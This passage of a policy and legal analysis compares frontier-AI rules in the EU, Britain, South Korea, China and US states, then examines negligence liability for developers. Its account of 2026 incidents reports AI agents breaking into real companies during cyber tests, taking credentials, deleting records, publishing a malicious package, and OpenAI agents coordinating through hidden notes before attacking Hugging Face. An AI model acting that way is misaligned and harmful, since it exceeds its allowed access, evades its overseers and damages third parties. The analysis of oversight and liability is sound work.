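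The companies' argument looks stronger for a model they had not yet released than for one already on sale. If the argument succeeds, the Act will be weakest for unreleased models, including those that employees at both companies reportedly think are too unsafe to release.

### Staff, scope and burden

A common criticism is that the AI Office has too few people to check what providers tell it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the code's drafters had called for 100, along with higher pay and faster hiring. Uuk describes an open letter arguing that the EU needs the capacity to verify providers' computation and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations.

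The Commission has responded partly by bringing in outside help. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The office can also hire independent experts. These steps should help with individual investigations, but someone still has to read every report closely enough to know which models to investigate.

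The drafters have also criticized the computation threshold. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement on its publication, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them well behind the best. They wanted to keep the threshold, and pointed out that the Commission can raise it, add measures of ability, make it easier for providers to contest the presumption, or announce that it will focus on the most advanced models. Raising the threshold is the simplest option, but it would miss more models that achieve dangerous abilities with less computation. A quick way to contest the presumption seems better, if the AI Office has the staff to run it.

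Providers complain about the burden. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The chapter addresses the burden by calling for effort proportionate to risk. Small and medium-sized companies can write less detailed reports, and a provider can reuse earlier assessments that are still valid.

Much of the code describes what OpenAI and Anthropic already do, since both publish long system cards and work with external evaluators. A newer company with a model just over the threshold may find it harder to comply. To use the exemption meant to reduce the burden, it might want to show that its model is no more dangerous than a rival's. But it can use the rival's model as a reference only if it knows enough about that model to have done the full assessment itself, which rules out most closed models. The exemption therefore mostly helps companies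 that already have a model of their own to compare with.

### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain relies on agreements with developers. The AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so a request from the White House was enough to keep Mythos 5.1 from it in September 2026. The government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but testing remains voluntary. The institute's strength is its staff, and the EU code's drafters cited it as an example because it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without any regulation to enforce. The EU has strong legal powers but a small team to use them.

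South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and meet other criteria on how advanced and risky they are. Developers have to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The law doesn't require an external evaluator or official approval before release. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, for offences such as ignoring an order to correct a violation. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, publicity and its relationship with the ministry probably matter more than the fine.

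China comes closest to requiring permission before release, but its rules mainly address harmful content rather than extreme risks. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A national standard in force since November 2025 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The questions test for content such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding. A model such as Kimi K3 could pass the content test without anyone measuring how well it can attack a company's network.

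## What United States law and policy require

No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model before releasing it. The binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois, whose laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. The federal government runs its own testing programme, but developers join voluntarily and the government has kept most of its terms secret.

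### Three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version, signed on March 27, 2026, is very similar to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, which was the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

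The comparison below is based on the texts of three laws: *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archived copy; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
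| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Developers with full duties | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| What they publish about testing | A safety framework and, at each release, summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
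| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |

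The computation threshold is the same as South Korea's. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed it, by the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*. The laws also count later training, so they cover a model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its initial run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning.

A developer that passes the computation threshold but not the revenue threshold has much lighter duties. It has to publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, report critical incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish anything about its tests. California's legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous enough to require another law.

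All three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. A model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a model carried out under a criminal's close direction would seem to fall outside this definition, however much damage it caused. This gap is surprising because help with hacking is one of the main dangers developers test for.

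### Developers write the rules they must follow

None of these laws sets a test that a model has to pass. A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company sets the thresholds and decides how much outside testing to do. A developer that did very little outside testing could apparently comply by saying so in its framework.

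A developer's framework has legal force because the law requires the developer to follow it. In the earlier hacking-test example, a developer whose framework set the threshold at 50% would break the law if its model scored 66% and it released the model without stronger safeguards. A rival with a 70% threshold could lawfully release the same model without them.

The first developer could also raise its own threshold to 70% before the release. It would have to publish and justify the change, but the laws allow 30 days for that, so the public might not learn of it until the model was already on sale. The report due at release limits how much a developer can hide, since it has to summarise the risk assessment and the results.

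New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, went further by banning large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the definition of critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act has no such ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* (2026).

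These penalties are small for the companies. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 3%. Only the states' attorneys general can bring cases under the laws, which give victims no new right to sue.

New York and Illinois have one rule that resembles licensing, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not the safety of its models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's new office can also make rules requiring further reports, so the state's requirements could become more demanding without another vote by the legislature.

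### Incidents, internal use and employees

The short deadlines for reporting incidents apply only to critical safety incidents, which fall into four categories. Two are loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, which count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

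The duty to report incidents may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The agents later used the notes to share partial attacks and hand over work. If nobody was injured, the developer would have to report such an incident only if this behaviour amounted to deceiving the company, which is debatable.

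The state laws are in some ways stronger than the EU's code on internal use. A developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the developer must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risks every three months. State officials could therefore learn about the powerful unreleased models that Axios reported on in November, but the public might not, because the summaries are exempt from public records laws. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, though it may then be breaking its own framework.

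California also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The provision does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators, so it alone would not protect conversations with METR like those in dispute at OpenAI.

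### The Illinois audit

From January 1, 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to do so. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says advocates had also pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law required them.

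The auditor checks the developer's conduct and does not have to test the model. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and publication, explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. If a developer commits in its framework to 20 days of biological testing for a model, the auditor can check whether that testing took place, but the developer decides in the framework whether 20 days is enough.

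The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the developer still chooses the auditor each year. The act also doesn't specify whether a firm that earns fees from testing a developer's models can audit that developer.

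Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require them to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets but may make it harder for auditors to defend a critical finding later.

The developer gets the auditor's report first and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. Either can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report must list the people involved, explain the method and describe how the auditor managed conflicts of interest, so outsiders will at least be able to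 compare auditors.

### A secret test for hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models have reached that level.

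The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may get the model later than the partners do. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU code.

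The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore decline to submit a covered model, or submit it and release it whatever the government finds. The order is also narrow, and would not cover a model that could help a novice make a virus but was mediocre at hacking.

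The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. If officials can require this by other means, a developer may feel less free to refuse the review than the order suggests.

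Critics object most to the NSA's role. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, argues that only the second step, in which the developer hands over the model, is voluntary. In the first step, the NSA decides whether to designate the model, using a benchmark that the developer can't see or contest. Breaking Defense (2026), which quotes him, notes that the agencies need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

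The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism: because the NSA's director can both set and apply the standard, nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't rely on developers for funding. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking.

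The usual reasons for keeping test tasks secret apply here too, but they apply less strongly to the threshold and least strongly to the rules of the review.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework on time, at the start of August, but the White House didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone".

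Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended or heard about a White House meeting on August 4. According to Nolan, it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the meeting said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". The government wants to review models that are as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies review them in secure environments that log all access.

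One reported term would limit use of the model by the developer's employees during the review. If that is accurate, the framework briefly restricts internal use, which most rules on release do not cover.

Open-weight models seem to be left out, including the Chinese ones that officials in Washington worry about most. The government can still test such a model after its launch, as it did with Kimi K3. The exclusion spares open-weight developers some paperwork, but Nolan reports that some of them worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

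In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, also objected, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". In September federal agencies were sued over the framework, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A coalition from the left and right also called for its publication that month (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished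 on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The White House accord

The administration added voluntary commitments on September 29, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported the first firm deadlines on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

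If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without common standards. The commitments are also voluntary, so missing a deadline doesn't break the law.

### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law displaces state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can say explicitly that a statute replaces state rules. Courts can also find preemption when a company can't obey both laws, when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, or when Congress meant to regulate a whole field alone. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the White House has tried to pressure states instead. An order that preceded the RAISE Act sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits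 and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention preemption.

The usual argument for preemption is that developers can't cope with fifty different laws. So far, the states have avoided much of this problem by copying one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate the same models nationwide. The laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and the audit requirement, so a developer can largely comply with all three by following the strictest. The argument for preemption would be stronger if other states set conflicting thresholds or required different tests.

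Each of the three laws also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include equivalent outside audits, and a developer that then breaks the federal standard breaks the Illinois act too. The White House accord probably doesn't qualify as it stands, because it is a set of commitments, not a law, regulation or guidance document that requires audits.

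Congress could set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or a single national standard that prevents them from adding requirements. A single standard would be simpler for developers, but a weak one could eliminate Illinois's audit requirement without replacing it. Whether federal law should also block lawsuits for damages is a separate question.

### Proposals in Congress

The bills and drafts in Congress can be compared on four points: who tests a model, who can block its release, what they would have to prove, and what happens to state law. Anthropic's draft addresses these points reasonably clearly. The company circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The table compares the draft with the rules already in place.

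| | Who tests | Who can block a release | On what showing | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer, with as much outside help as it chooses | Nobody | None | Remains, unless federal law overrides it |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | None | Not addressed |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some of it |

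Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

"Imminent" may be the most important word in the draft, because before release, the harm a model might do usually depends on people who don't yet have access to it. The government might prove that a model can design a dangerous virus but struggle to show that anyone is about to use it for that. A court could read the word more broadly for a model whose weights are about to become public, since nobody could reverse the release. If Congress wants a power that works before release, it would do better to require evidence of a severe capability and inadequate safeguards.

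The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a civilian-led federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. Nolan reports that one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". This would be a direct alternative to the NSA's role under the executive order. Civilian evaluators would still need classified information about what foreign hackers can do, so they would have to work with the NSA.

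Other legislative efforts include Senate talks involving John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and an outline for a SAFE AI Act. The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment frameworks and security testing.

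### Publish first, or ask permission?

The main argument for starting with transparency is that the tests are immature, and their scores still depend heavily on each laboratory's methods. A pass mark set in law now could easily be wrong, and developers would have a strong reason to train their models to meet it. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes in each developer's approach and lets legislators see which methods work before making them compulsory. California's legislature took roughly this view. It found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

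Transparency requirements are also harder to abuse than approval powers. An agency that can block a model can favour the companies it likes or demand concessions unrelated to safety. Small developers would find it harder than large ones to pay for a long approval process, and the dispute over the August framework shows how quickly they suspect large developers of writing the rules.

The best argument for mandatory approval is that publication does not by itself stop a dangerous release. A developer could report that its model had passed a severe threshold, explain why it considered its safeguards adequate, and release the model the same day. If it was wrong, a $1 million penalty would come too late to prevent the harm. The argument is especially strong for open-weight models. Competition also makes it risky to rely on each company's restraint, since a developer that waits may lose customers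 to one that doesn't.

A rough calculation suggests where approval would be worthwhile. If a review costs society *c* by delaying a useful model, prevents a harm of size *h*, and reduces the probability of that harm by *d*, it is worth having when

*d* · *h* > *c*.

If a month's delay costs $500 million, a review would have to reduce the probability of a $100 billion harm by more than half a percentage point to justify the delay. For a harm of $1 billion, the states' threshold for catastrophic risk, the reduction would have to exceed 50 percentage points, which is very unlikely for any ordinary release. These figures are only illustrative, and measuring harm by property damage leaves out deaths, but they suggest reserving approval for a few models that could do enormous harm. Test quality also matters a great deal, because the benefit of a review depends on how far it lowers the risk, and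 a poor test may hardly lower it.

The two approaches are compatible. Every large developer could publish its framework and results, while a regulator could stop only models whose own test results put them past a severe threshold without adequate safeguards. That seems better than either approach alone, provided the regulator is free from political interference. Giving this power to the present testing centre would not be reassuring, because its staff report informally to the White House, according to PBS News.

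## When a developer is liable for carelessness

None of the three state laws on frontier models gives victims a new right to sue, so someone harmed by a model usually has to rely on much older law. The most general claim is negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In California, according to an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, everyone is responsible for injuries that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes to others. A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under this rule, however large the harm.

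### What a victim has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant was legally required to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position. When a company's own activity injures someone, American courts usually find a duty. They are more reluctant when a third person did the harm, because the law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else. The victim of an attack by a developer's customer may never have dealt with the developer. The victim will argue that the developer created the danger by supplying the model, while the developer will argue that its only alleged fault was failing to control a user.

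Breach means the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. This is hard to judge in an industry where each company chooses its own tests and thresholds. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, the American judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable because their boats had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. He did so even though tug owners did not generally supply radios. A developer that skips a cheap and useful test may be careless even if its rivals skip it too.

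Causation means that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was of a foreseeable kind. If the alleged breach is failing to run a test, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that this would have prevented the harm. Causation can also be hard to prove in practice because a model can answer the same request differently each time, so repeating a conversation may not reproduce what went wrong.

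Damage has to be of a kind the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage count, but pure economic loss usually doesn't. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A court may see many harms from AI, such as an interrupted service, as closer to lost income than to property damage.

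### Learned Hand's test

Hand is better known for a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. If the precaution only reduces the risk, *P* is the size of the reduction.

Suppose a $10 million test would cut the chance of a $50 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, because the developer would fix what it found. The expected harm it prevents is

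(1/1,000 − 1/2,000) × $50 billion = $25 million.

That is more than the test costs, so a developer that skips it is careless. The answer changes with the starting probability, even if the test always halves the risk:

| Chance of the loss without the test | Chance with the test | Expected harm prevented | Is it careless to skip the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | $250 million | Yes |
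| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $25 million | Yes |
| 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,000 | $10 million | Borderline |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $2.5 million | No |

Nobody can measure these probabilities well. There is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from, and one well-informed expert could reasonably put the chance at 1 in 1,000 while another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Capability tests don't give a probability either, because the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people try to cause one and what they need besides the AI.

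The cost of the test is easier to estimate but also open to dispute. If the test delays the release, a court could count some of the lost benefit as part of that cost. In the original example, skipping the test would be reasonable if the delay cost more than $15 million. A developer that could have run the test alongside its other work would not have this excuse.

Even a victim who proves breach may lose on causation. In the example, the test halves the risk, so if the catastrophe happens, there is a 50% chance that the test would have prevented it. Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. A clearly careless developer could therefore pay nothing. Evidence about the particular case might change this, such as logs showing that the attacker relied on exactly the ability that the test measures.

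Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. They usually have to decide what a reasonable company would have done, so a specific warning that the developer ignored will probably matter more than any estimate of *P*. Hand's formula is most useful when a precaution is so cheap that any plausible value of *P* would justify it.

### When someone else misuses the model

When a third party deliberately commits a crime, often only the criminal is liable for the harm. But a careless defendant is usually liable too if the crime was one of the risks that made their conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk can't put all the blame on the thief who takes one, because theft is the reason for guarding the keys.

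Frontier developers will struggle to argue that harm from weapons or hacking was unforeseeable, since they write threat models about both. A court might still want something more specific than general awareness of the danger, such as signs that a particular user was planning an attack.

Recent claims against OpenAI are partly about such signs. AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026), citing the Associated Press, describes a federal suit by the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman "input and assistance", and that it should have had guardrails to alert others or the police when a user appeared to be planning imminent harm. Florida authorities have said that ChatGPT provided information about timing, location, and the type of weapon and ammunition. OpenAI could dispute causation by arguing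 that much of this information is easy to find elsewhere, but that would not fully answer the claim that it should have alerted someone.

The law firm Edelson's complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges negligent entrustment as well as ordinary negligence and product defects. The usual example of negligent entrustment is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. For a hosted model, the equivalent would be keeping an account open after learning that its owner was dangerous. Developers that monitor their users are therefore the most exposed to this claim, even though monitoring is one of the best ways to prevent misuse. A developer probably can't avoid liability by choosing not to monitor, since a court can also consider what the developer should have known.

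Safeguards help a developer because they are evidence of reasonable care, and because someone who needed great skill and persistence to defeat them looks more like an independent cause of the harm. But a safeguard may hurt the developer if the developer knows it is broken. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra without correcting the DNA-screening problem that SecureBio reported, a victim could have pointed to a specific, known and repairable fault.

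Negligent entrustment fits open-weight models badly because the developer doesn't know who downloads them. The carelessness would have to lie in the decision to publish. A developer could hardly claim that it didn't expect anyone to remove the safeguards. But whoever removed them acted deliberately after the developer had lost control of the model, which strengthens the argument that the removal broke the chain of causation. It is uncertain which argument a court would accept.

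Whether a model caused the harm also depends on what the attacker could have done without it. In the earlier example of an uplift trial, the model doubled the success rate, so about half of those who succeeded with it would probably have succeeded anyway. A victim with no other evidence could again show only a 50% chance that the model made the difference. As freely available models improve, it will become harder to prove that any one of them did.

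### The intrusions of 2026

Models have broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The developers, or testers working with them, had told the models to hack something, and no outside criminal was involved.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents. In each, Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners, built the test environments, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

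| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs | It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
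| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until it concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Unauthorised access |

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), citing METR's investigation, reports that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

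Duty should be the easiest element to prove in these cases. A company that runs hacking agents without their usual safeguards creates a danger itself, much like a company that tests explosives, and it should owe care to the people nearby, who on the internet could be almost anyone. Irregular probably owed a similar duty because it built the environments, and a victim could sue both companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access in the UK AI Security Institute's test, so a claim over that test would instead have to concern the decision to allow access and the supervision that followed.

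The victims of Claude's intrusions have a strong case that Anthropic breached its duty of care. Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time. It also says Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were off limits. Its first review found that six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in. If each break-in had cost its victims $500,000 (an illustrative figure), the total would be $3 million, far more than the cost of checking whether a test network is connected to the internet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as partly blaming "a failure of operational security".

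OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, and they escaped through a previously unknown flaw that it may not have been careless to miss. A claim that OpenAI monitored the agents poorly would be stronger than a claim that it contained them poorly, because they had been leaving one another notes since early May.

A victim could also argue that a developer trained or tested the model itself carelessly. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models also showed biased reasoning and recklessness. For example, Mythos 5 kept deciding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. But Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, and its audits before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. A court would judge Anthropic's care by what the company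 knew or should have known at the time. A developer whose model does the same thing in 2027 will find it much harder to argue that it could not have known about the problem.

Causation looks straightforward in the Claude incidents because the company believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The victims might recover less because Claude got in partly through their weak passwords, and California courts can reduce an award in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault.

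Damage may be the hardest element to prove. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Their main costs may be investigating it, replacing credentials and restoring records, and a court could treat much of that as pure economic loss, which negligence law often does not cover. A court is more likely to count deleted records as damaged property. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a system recover the cost of checking what an intruder altered, but only if the intruder acted knowingly. A victim of a developer's carelessness may therefore be unable to recover that cost under either law.

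### Can a developer blame the model?

An employer normally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, and some scholars would apply the same rule to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent can't commit one because it has no legal duties to break. The paper therefore suggests giving agents legal duties. Until a legislature or court does that, a victim suing for negligence has to show that the people or companies behind the agent were careless.

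A developer might try to use the same gap as a defence by arguing that the model caused the harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, rules this out in California. Under the resulting California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

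Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The victim still has to prove all four elements, and the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk notes that defendants can also present evidence that others were at fault, so Anthropic could blame Irregular.

California forbids developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously, but judges will find it hard to tell that defence from a real argument about foreseeability. Anthropic could not say that Mythos 5 chose to attack PyPI. It could apparently say that no reasonable company would have expected a model to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, so that it could open an email account and upload a malicious package. That argument becomes weaker the more generally the court frames the question, because although the exact sequence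 was surprising, it was not surprising that a model told to hack would hack whatever it could reach.

### The suits against OpenAI

A nonprofit brought the first major claim over the Hugging Face attack. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco in a complaint dated September 29. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems or causing its agents to do so, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". It wants the court to prevent another attack (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

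LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted autonomously. But AB 316 doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the company could instead argue that nobody there knew what the agents were doing. The outcome may therefore depend on what staff knew and when. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards.

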